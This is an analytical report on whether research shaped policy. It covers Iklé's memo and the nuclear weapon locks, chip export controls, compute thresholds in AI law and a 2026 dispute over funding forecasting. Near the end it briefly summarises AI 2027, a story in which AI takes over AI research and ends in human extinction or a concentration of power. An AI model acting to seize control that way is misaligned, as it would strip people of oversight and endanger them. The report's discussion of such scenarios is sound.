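In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, Iklé (2005) recalls that his study recommended coded locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. General Curtis LeMay heard about it and, in Iklé's words, ordered a "blizzard of actions to implement every one of the recommendations".

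He was in a position to know about the briefing, but he was writing about his own achievement 47 years after the memo, and parts of his account are hard to reconcile with other records. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) says that the military strongly opposed the locks, because officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that the weapons would become less reliable. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the existing arrangements needed no change, according to the document summaries in OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). In August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision about locks for the Air Force's Minuteman missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). LeMay may well have acted quickly on the two-person rule, which needed no new hardware,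 but he can't have implemented every recommendation about locks that quickly.

### Three rival explanations

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had begun work on at least one of Iklé's proposals, more sensors, before he published it. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes an Air Force safety review in January 1958, nine months before Iklé's memo. The reviewers wrote that anyone who understood a warhead's circuits could detonate it with a little equipment and time. The Sandia engineer Bob Peurifoy responded at once by adding switches that would close only after they sensed the motion of a missile in flight.

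Such a sensor is no use in a demolition charge, because soldiers carry the charge into place and it never flies. Donald Wilkes, another Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that an operator could close from outside the weapon by sending a series of electrical pulses. In 1960 two of his colleagues described Sandia's new components to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in what Stevens calls a routine briefing. That December Agnew travelled with members of Congress who were worried about who really controlled American weapons in Europe. When he returned, he realised that the coded switch could address their concern.

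Pressure from the members, who belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, is another possible cause. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, Ramey describes a closed session in February 1960. A well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning, and President Eisenhower was publicly discussing the custody of weapons with NATO allies that same day. Bellovin also lists congressional pressure among the reasons for the locks.

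That pressure came from a fear that an ally might seize a weapon, which Bellovin considers the original motive. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until there were plans to install the locks.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options, including one that put locks on every weapon assigned to allied forces but not on those of American forces. Kennedy chose the widest and most expensive option, which covered both and cost about $23 million. This suggests he was also worried about unauthorised use by Americans, which was closer to Iklé's concern. Another possible reason is that locking only the allies' weapons would have insulted them, and the order does mention political problems between the two groups.

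### Putting the memo to the test

The evidence for the claim that Iklé's memo led to Kennedy's order is mostly weak:

| Evidence | Kind of test | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The memo came before Agnew's briefing in 1960 and the order in 1962 | Hoop | The claim survives, as it would for anything published in the 1950s |
| Iklé visited Sandia and looked at its hardware while working on the problem | Straw in the wind | Slightly favourable, but engineers may have given Iklé the idea |
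| Stevens calls the memo "perhaps the first conceptualization" of the lock | Straw in the wind | Favourable on who thought of it first, but he traces the device to Wilkes's switch |
| The released text of the order and Wiesner's advice mentions neither Iklé nor RAND | Straw in the wind | Slightly unfavourable, since such documents seldom credit anyone |
| Iklé remembers LeMay carrying out all his proposals | Potential smoking gun | Weak without a record from the time, and partly contradicted |

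Stevens's remark is more persuasive than it would be from most people because he spent three decades at or near Sandia and had good reason to give the laboratory all the credit, yet he gave some to an outsider. However, he wasn't involved in developing the coded lock and relied on documents and conversations with people who were.

A meeting in the Department of State's *List of Documents* is a better lead. On 21 February 1961 four men discussed the safety and stability of nuclear weapons. They included Wiesner, who later wrote the advice to Kennedy; Marvin Stern, who proposed mechanical and electronic locks to the Pentagon the same year; and Wohlstetter, presumably Albert Wohlstetter, a leading strategist at RAND. The memo could plausibly have reached the White House through this meeting. If the five-page record shows Wohlstetter explaining Iklé's proposal and Wiesner hearing of it for the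 first time, it would be nearly conclusive evidence for this route. If they talked only about Soviet missiles, the route becomes less plausible.

Others besides Iklé worried about unbalanced individuals with access to a bomb. In December 1960, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, already treated the "mischievous psychotic" as a stock character. Wiesner's advice two years later begins its list of aims with the danger from "an individual psychotic". Wiesner could have picked up the idea almost anywhere, so the phrase's similarity to the memo is weak evidence that Iklé influenced him.

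### Used, necessary, beneficial

The memo was probably used. Stevens writes that it raised attention to the risk at a national level, supported the laboratories' continuing research, and helped lead to a formal programme for screening people in sensitive nuclear jobs. That is a stronger record of use than most policy papers have. But Iklé was not solely responsible, because Stevens also credits an Air Force officer, John Rawlings, with seeing that hardware couldn't make weapons safe enough without disciplined people.

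The memo is much less likely to have been necessary. If Iklé had studied something else in 1958, Sandia would still have had a coded switch without a use, Congress would still have been angry about custody, and Kennedy would still have been nervous about the weapons in Turkey and Italy. Someone would probably have seen that the switch could address these concerns by 1962 or soon after. The congressional committee and Wilkes's switch are more likely to have been necessary, and if both were, they share the credit.

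The memo could still have mattered by speeding up the introduction of the locks. If it brought them forward by six months, it contributed six months of whatever protection they gave. This modest claim may be true, but nobody can test it without knowing when officials would otherwise have acted.

The memo's history can't show whether the locks lowered the chance of catastrophe. They could clearly have helped, because a soldier or thief without the code can't easily set off the weapon. Wiesner expected the equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against individual psychotics. He didn't think it could fully protect a weapon from an organised group that had seized it, because designers hadn't yet found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when tampered with.

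The locks were also slow to arrive. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the programme the highest priority, and planners had expected to finish by August 1964. Yet Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, twelve years after the order. That year the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons, the kind of danger the locks were meant to prevent.

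Installing a lock on a weapon may add little protection if the lock is not used properly. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes asking Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary under Kennedy, about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara was confident that they had worked as intended. Blair told him that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros. The Air Force denied this in 2014. Bellovin gives the same code, but he spoke six months after Blair's article appeared, so his account may not be independent. If Blair is right, the locks on those missiles added little protection and gave the defence secretary false confidence.

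Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident. This is weak evidence that the locks worked, because none had detonated by accident before 1962 either. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an accidental or unauthorised detonation was 0.5% without locks and 0.25% with them. The chance of getting through 50 years safely would be 78% without locks and 88% with them. Someone who began with even odds that the locks worked this well should therefore raise the probability only to 53% after 50 safe years. Process tracing calls evidence this weak a "straw in the wind".

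Close calls may be more informative because there are more of them. In Scouras's edited collection on the risk of nuclear war, Andrew Bennett counts thirteen cases in which a weapon came close to an accidental or unauthorised detonation. An investigator could ask whether a coded lock would have made a difference in each case. Many of the accidents were plane crashes, where the danger comes from fire and impact, and a coded lock does little to protect against either.

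Experts have mostly had to rely on judgement. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), analysts first assessed the danger of unauthorised use by asking experts, and later by studying how hard it was to defeat the safeguards. The later method can show that a lock is hard to defeat, but not how often anybody would have tried or whether one unauthorised explosion would have started a war.

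The locks may also have changed where the weapons went. Bellovin says that generals came to accept the locks because they could then place small nuclear weapons nearer the front line without fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Kennedy had also been holding back weapons from Europe until there were plans for locks. If the locks reduced the danger from each weapon by 60%, but the army kept twice as many in dangerous places, the total danger would fall by only 20%. If it kept three times as many, the danger would rise by 20%. The most important unknown is therefore how many weapons the United States would have kept in Europe without the locks.

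## Policy case studies: AI chip export controls and computing thresholds

Several researchers who argued for American controls on chip exports to China went on to work in the White House and helped design them, whereas Fred Iklé argued for locks on nuclear weapons from a think tank. The controls of October 2022 are therefore one of the strongest known cases of indirect research influencing AI policy, but it is much harder to tell whether they made a catastrophe less likely.

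### From a think tank to the White House

Training advanced AI takes large numbers of fast chips, which only a few factories can make. Khan and Flynn (2020) reported in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China had about 2%. They estimated that if the three countries refused to sell this equipment to China, its share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Weighted by chip quality, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

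Saif Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned the argument into a set of policy options for officials. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended controls the same year.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes what happened next. By 2021 Khan had joined the Biden administration, along with CSET's director, Jason Matheny, its scholars Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, and Chris McGuire from the commission. They had instructions from as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. In August, China held military exercises around Taiwan after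 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and officials became more anxious to act.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 7 October 2022 that required exporters to get a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, which BIS would refuse by default. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the rule covered chips that passed both of two thresholds, 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second threshold limited the rule to chips for the data centres that train large AI models and excluded those in game consoles. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment and its components, and made it much harder for Chinese companies to design AI chips with American software and have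 them made abroad.

### Papers and people

Comparing Khan's 2021 paper with later policy is a simple way to separate the influence of the text from that of its author.

| Issue | What Khan recommended in January 2021 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Refuse licences, together with allies | Refused licences from October 2022, at first alone; Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023 |
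| AI chips for civilian use in China | Keep selling them | Stopped sales of the most powerful ones |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them only in serious cases where allies won't cooperate | Controlled the most powerful ones worldwide |
| Chips rented through the cloud | Vet and control large purchases | Left a gap that BIS addressed in November 2026 |

The papers can explain the controls on equipment, but not the ban on AI chips. Khan had warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, and in 2020 he and Flynn had argued that continued sales would discourage China from making its own chips. Less than two years after the second paper, he was helping design a policy that ended sales of the best AI chips to all of China.

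He may have changed his mind, or his superiors may have overruled him. There was also a good reason to doubt his original advice. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres in 2015, but the centres got them anyway through shell companies. If the US can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, it can only keep chips from the military by banning sales to both.

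This fits the field-building model of research, in which most of the value comes from the people who do the work. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". The papers may still have helped these researchers get their jobs.

The controls also weakened after the experts left, which may be evidence of their influence. In 2025 the second Trump administration closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had played a key role in designing the controls, and BIS lost at least 30% of its staff working on export policy and licences. That August the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip it had banned earlier in the year, in return for 15% of the revenue. The loss of experts may have caused this change, but the new president also had different priorities and might have made the same deal if they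 had all stayed.

### Would the controls have come anyway?

The first Trump administration had already tried to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Its first attempt, in 2019, did little because suppliers could ship from outside the United States. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, calls the approach "clumsy". In 2020 officials closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. They also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines. Khan and Flynn's paper can't have caused the Dutch government's decision not to renew an export licence for those machines, because the paper was published afterwards and calls the decision "a commendable start".

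McGuire told The Wire China that his group had noticed the weak point in China's supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

Officials also had military reasons to act. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rule by China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, and cites an assessment by the US intelligence agencies. Its background section credits no think tank, though official documents rarely do. An account by two New York Times reporters, republished in the NZ Herald in 2022, describes officials reacting to intelligence reports that China was using supercomputers to develop hypersonic weapons and break American codes. It draws on about two dozen interviews and doesn't mention CSET.

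The two accounts also differ on Russia. The New York Times reporters write that the plan gained momentum in 2022 as the government tested its economic weapons on Russia. The Wire China reports influence in the opposite direction, with the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asking at a Christmas party in 2021 why the measures planned for China shouldn't be used against Russia too. Both could be true. The plan for China could have inspired the sanctions on Russia, and using those sanctions could then have made officials more confident about the plan.

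The US would probably have imposed some new controls on chipmaking equipment without CSET. Biden reportedly told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, and Republicans in Congress wanted to go further. It is less obvious that another team would have restricted chips, design software, equipment and components together. CSIS thinks the combination mattered a great deal, because a ban on chip sales alone would have sent Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese competitors and helped them catch up. CSET's most plausible contribution is therefore a better-designed policy, and perhaps an earlier one. Historians could test this through process tracing if they found the plans that career officials at BIS had drafted before Khan and his colleagues arrived.

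### How the controls changed

The chip ban was weaker than it looked in its first year because Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for China, the A800 and H800, which BIS itself said offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Allen, 2025). BIS banned those chips too in October 2023. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

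BIS relaxed the controls further in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, buyers must screen their own customers, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. According to BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That goal differs from Sullivan's in 2022, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

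The government tightened the controls again in November. Until then, Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The January rule covers chips of up to 21,000 units, so the limit equals about 570 of the fastest chips it covers. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

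Khan had described this gap almost six years earlier and had also suggested a threshold for large purchases, but this is weak evidence that his paper influenced the rule. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, long after most of the original team had left. Anyone watching Chinese companies rent American chips could have seen the problem, so officials could have arrived at the same idea on their own.

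### Did slowing China make AI safer?

The argument that the controls lowered catastrophic risk starts with the size of the American lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions and still win. Chip controls might allow more precautions by widening the American lead. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have significantly set back China's efforts to make AI chips. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told legislators that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

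Critics reply that the controls gave China a stronger reason to stop depending on American technology. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they "turbocharged" China's replacement of American chipmaking tools, which also costs American toolmakers revenue they could have spent on research. Steinfeld's *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025) calls the U.S. government's actions "actively counterproductive" to its own goals. If so, the United States may have gained a few years of advantage but lost much of its ability to restrict China's chips later, when AI could be more dangerous.

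It is hard to know how much the controls contributed to China's push for self-reliance. When Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020, China was already planning to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years and hoped to be independent by 2030. Open trade can also help a country replace its suppliers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking tools with electric cars, where Tesla worked closely with local suppliers and over 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory were eventually made in China. It says China has done much better in electric cars mainly because chipmaking tools are much harder to build. CNAS (2026) also disputes the claim that more controls would drive self-reliance. These replies weaken the critics' argument, but they don't show that the controls had no effect on China's push.

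The evidence on the race itself is mixed. Allen, who is sympathetic to the controls, wrote in 2025 that China's AI industry was still competitive with America's. According to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that China was rejecting the H200. If that was right, China was willing to give up faster chips to protect its own suppliers. China also responded to the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile rival that has fallen behind may take more risks to catch up, so greater hostility could cancel out the benefit of a longer lead.

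Even if the controls gave American companies an extra year, that year would lower risk only if the companies spent some of it on safety, which the 2022 rule doesn't require. The rule restricts chips by destination, regardless of how carefully the buyer develops AI. One proposal in Khan's paper was much closer to the problem of catastrophic AI. Governments would track AI chips sold to countries of concern, then restrict developers there whose unsafe work might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. The US government adopted a broad restriction on China instead, so the part of the research that was most clearly about AI safety had the least visible effect.

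A researcher could look for signs that American companies used the time gained from export controls well. If their lead over Chinese competitors grew and they tested new models for longer, that would support the case for the controls. If they tested models for less time and cited China as the reason, it would be hard to argue that the controls had made them more cautious.

### A survey from the same think tank

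CSET also produced evidence that computing power matters less than many policymakers assume. It surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about what limited their work. More of them named talent than computing power as an important factor in a project's success, and more had rejected projects for lack of data than for lack of computing power. CSET concluded that computing power is not "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

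The survey results are a good reason to doubt that a chip ban would slow most of China's AI research, but they don't show that the export controls were a mistake. The researchers who used the most computing power were also the most worried about getting enough of it, and they are the people most likely to train the kind of model that could cause a catastrophe. The lead author, Musser (2023), described large language models as "important but anomalous". Researchers' answers about what limits them now are also weak evidence of what would happen if a government cut off their chips.

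According to *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET ran the survey in June and July 2022, after Biden had approved the controls, and published its report in 2023. The survey therefore couldn't have improved the decision to approve them, although it could have informed the later revisions.

Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the government had got the "scope, scale, and, critically, the timing right". Kevin Wolf was a senior fellow at CSET, so two people at the same think tank could reasonably draw quite different lessons about the value of controlling computing power. An evaluator who credits CSET with the controls should count both views.

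### How training compute became a legal threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers were estimating it years before any law mentioned it. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. For a large language model, a common approximation is

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,**

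where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

This measure is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training, when the model's abilities are still unknown. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU act would cover the model in the example above, but the American order would not.

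Both governments clearly used the research, since they adopted its unit of measurement. But it can't have determined their thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten. Each government chose its threshold based on how many companies it wanted to cover and how much it was willing to ask of them. Without this research, regulators might have relied on a model's number of users or its test results, which the EU can also take into account.

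| Rule | Threshold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Control on exporting model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10²⁶ | The government never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The duties began in August 2025; the Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026 |
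| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | It took effect in January 2026 |

California's legislators used the 10²⁶ computing threshold after Trump had revoked the executive order that made it famous. This suggests that a simple threshold can spread between governments without its inventors having to work in each one.

There is little evidence that the thresholds changed how developers behave. Companies' reports under the executive order were confidential, and by outside estimates the first models above 10²⁶ came out in early 2025, around the time the order ended. In Europe, most of the leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, although Meta refused. The code commits them to managing severe risks, but several had already published their own safety policies in 2023 and 2024. Signing shows that they took the law seriously, but it doesn't show that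 they changed how they test their models. An evaluator could look for such a change by comparing a company's safety tests before and after August 2025, or its treatment of models just above and just below the threshold.

Capable models can also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 competed with leading models when it came out in December 2024. The export controls didn't prevent its training either, because DeepSeek legally used H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls.

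### What the two cases say about influence and risk

Both cases show that indirect research can shape AI policy. The chip researchers had the most influence after they became officials, and they used it partly to do things their papers had advised against. The researchers who measured training compute gave legislators a unit that was easy to copy. An evaluator would underrate the chip researchers by counting only citations, and the compute researchers by counting only government jobs.

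Research can also influence policy only briefly. BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips as powerful as the H200 for just over three years, and the American reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. A funder who credits a programme with a policy change should count the benefit only for as long as the policy lasted, plus the benefit of any parts of it that survived in later rules.

The effect of both policies on catastrophic risk remains unknown. Computing thresholds that lead to reporting and testing seem more likely to help than to harm, although the benefit may be close to zero if developers would have reported and tested anyway. The export controls could have had a much larger effect in either direction. Estimating it would require knowing how much the controls delayed Chinese developers, what American developers did with the extra time, and how much harder the controls have made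 it for the two governments to agree on limits.

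## The record of forecasting research

Officials could judge the chip export controls better if they knew how much the controls had delayed Chinese developers, and supplying such estimates is a forecaster's job. But a forecast can lower risk only if it changes someone's decision, and many accurate, widely read forecasts probably never do.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if some danger is real. It is worth buying whenever the probability of the danger is above 10%, so an official who puts the probability at 20% will buy it.

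Now suppose a perfect forecaster can tell the official whether the danger is real. The official will buy the safeguard only in the 20% of cases where it is needed, and so will pay 2 on average. The forecast saves 8, which is its value of information. Less decisive forecasts are worth less:

| Where the forecast can move the estimate of 20% | What the official does | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
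| To 0% or 100% | Buys only if the danger is real | 8 |
| To 5% or 35%, with equal chances | Buys only at 35% | 2.5 |
| To 15% or 25%, with equal chances | Buys either way | 0 |

The last forecast is worth nothing for this decision, even though the official would learn from it and excellent forecasters might have made it. Small changes in the estimate matter only near the threshold. If the official had started at 11%, a forecast that moved the estimate to 8% or 14% would save 1 on average.

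Likewise, an error in a forecast does harm only if it changes the decision. Suppose the true probability is 20%. If a bad forecast persuades the official that it is 60%, the official still buys the safeguard and the error does no harm. If the forecast persuades the official that it is 5%, the official does not buy the safeguard, and the expected cost rises from 10 to 20.

### Choosing better questions

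The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a related idea to choose questions for forecasters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance. A question scored well if its answer was likely to change their estimates substantially.

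The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The best new question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would settle 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

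The sample was only eight people, and they had to make some of these forecasts in a minute or less. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that forecasters' favourite questions are a poor guide to what is worth knowing.

The bigger limitation is that FRI's score measures the expected change in a belief, while the benefit in the example depends on the official changing a decision. A forecast that moves the official's estimate from 20% to 15% or 25% would score positively but save nothing if the decision stayed the same.

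For example, one of the study's questions asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away some important freedom on a large scale, such as by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, and thought extinction more than twice as likely if such an event happened as if it didn't. Suppose the event has a 10% chance and exactly doubles the risk. The experts' estimate would then rise to 31% if it happened and fall to 15% if it didn't. A government willing to act at a 10% risk of extinction would act in both cases. A government with a threshold of 25% would act only if the event happened, so the answer would be useful to it, but it might have to wait until 2030 to find out.

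The score also doesn't show whether an event causes the risk or only reveals it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised by the doubling, because an alarming event might frighten governments into acting, making extinction less likely. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event. It added that in its companion study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the participants most worried about AI expected the risk to be lower after warnings that killed many people.

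McCaslin and colleagues intend forecasts to inform decisions. In their ideal project, forecasters go on to estimate how much various policies would reduce the risk, then ask policymakers whether the results are useful. These later stages could make a forecast worth the effort, but they are also the stages with the least public evidence.

### The case for ending the funding

The 2026 dispute over forecasting was about this lack of evidence. It began when a critic who had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, argued that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it, including tens of millions on FRI and millions a year on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The $100 million figure is rough, because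 the critic named the main recipients but gave no itemised total.

The critic's argument relies on a rule that these funders already accept. They often back long shots in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, but this only works if they stop funding the ones that fail. The critic expected to see results after so much money had been spent on forecasting. Supporters of other causes could point to hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed. The critic could find no comparable case in which somebody made a forecast and then demonstrably made a better decision about something important.

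The critic also argued that if forecasts were very useful, buyers would hire teams of forecasters or pay for markets on important questions, but that funders had mostly paid for websites and tools.

The critic thinks intelligent people keep forecasting because it is fun and has become part of the community's culture. Players get to be right when others are wrong, and someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's understanding. That feeling can be misleading, since the official in the example would buy the safeguard at either figure.

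Bed nets are a harsh standard for any kind of research, because a charity can count the nets and compare villages. AI legislation is a fairer comparison because advocates for a bill also work through other people's decisions, although they can at least point to a specific bill.

### The institute's reply

FRI's chief executive agreed with many of the criticisms and wrote that the impact so far was well short of what forecasting's supporters had hoped for, but gave several examples of influence. FRI had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out what safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. It had also advised senior US national security officials, done commissioned research to guide a large funder's grants, and given presentations to agencies including the Congressional Budget Office.

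In the most detailed public example, that funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament, who numbered 169 according to Hadshar and the institute, had predicted that models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The results also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The chief executive had heard from the funder that these findings helped inspire the invitation, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

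Most of FRI's other clients expect confidentiality, so it shows its case studies to its funders privately and lets them judge the value. In public, it uses prominent citations as one measure of success and has set targets for increasing them. The *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index*, several RAND reports, the New York Times and The Economist have cited its research.

The chief executive thinks that critics should compare forecasting with think tanks such as GovAI and CSET, or with organisations that collect data for everyone to use, because their benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. Governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so it could make sense to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. The chief executive also gives reasons to expect more from forecasting in future. AI may soon make good forecasts more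 than a hundred times cheaper, people who work on AI tend to like numbers, and the next few years should reveal a lot about which forecasters were right.

These are reasonable arguments for some funding. However, the chief executive was also disappointed by most evaluations of think tanks, and if nobody knows whether think tanks are worth their cost, being like one is weak evidence of value.

### What a citation shows

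Several people replied that research can be used without being beneficial. One wrote that the institute's defenders assumed its influence was good. Another doubted that FRI had changed the companies' scaling policies much, and suspected that if it had, superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies weaker. The chief executive answered that FRI's work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists broadly agree. That agreement reduces the worry but doesn't show that their estimates are correct.

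The benchmark case is worth examining because so much of it is public. The funder used the tournament's results, and they probably had some effect on its decision. But it might have acted without them, since anyone following AI could see that few tests were still difficult for models. Better benchmarks can help governments notice dangerous abilities, but they can also give companies new targets to train towards. The funder also has a stake in how this case is presented, because it pays for much of FRI's research, including the conditional trees study.

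A citation is weak evidence that a forecast changed a decision, because authors cite forecasts for many reasons. A journalist may want a striking number, and a civil servant may want support for a conclusion already in the draft. Suppose that one report in ten changes a decision, and that official documents cite 90% of those reports and 60% of the rest. Learning that a report was cited would then raise the chance that it changed a decision only from 10% to 14%.

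Setting forecasters a citation target could also change what they study. The conditional trees results suggest that the questions people like to answer are not usually the informative ones, and the same may be true of the answers newspapers like to print. An institute that wanted more citations might ask when AI will surpass humans, even if a regulator needed to know how many incidents a reporting rule would catch.

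FRI could collect better evidence while keeping its clients confidential. It could ask each client to record its plans before seeing the forecasts and its actions afterwards, then publish the share of clients who changed their plans. An outsider who had signed a confidentiality agreement could check the records and assess whether the changes were improvements.

One grantmaker who had funded forecasting defended it on different grounds, arguing that the benefit comes from the process, which makes people state their disagreements precisely and explain their reasoning. The grantmaker thought no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If the process is the main benefit, accuracy scores and citations both fail to measure it, and an evaluator should compare how an organisation argues before and after it takes up forecasting.

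Most people in this dispute had something at stake. The chief executive's job depends on funding for forecasting, as the critic pointed out. The critic had earned money and status from forecasting, which makes the criticism more credible, but had also made grants to other projects that compete for the same donors. The grantmaker was defending a kind of grant that their own organisation makes, and one commenter had applied for a job at FRI. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check.

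### Who read AI 2027, and what they did

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI forecast, is a story rather than the work of a panel. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over AI research in the next few years and quickly becomes superintelligent, which ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

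Few pieces of indirect research have reached anyone so senior, but people disagree about what Vance took from it. Some were disappointed that he discussed a pause in AI development mainly as something that might help China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president had mentioned a pause at all. To show that the scenario changed his decisions, and not only that he read it, a historian would need to find something Vance did or stopped doing because of it.

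Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House hearing in June 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing. This was close to the timetable in the *AI 2027* scenario, but Anthropic's leaders had their own forecasts and would probably have given much the same date without it.

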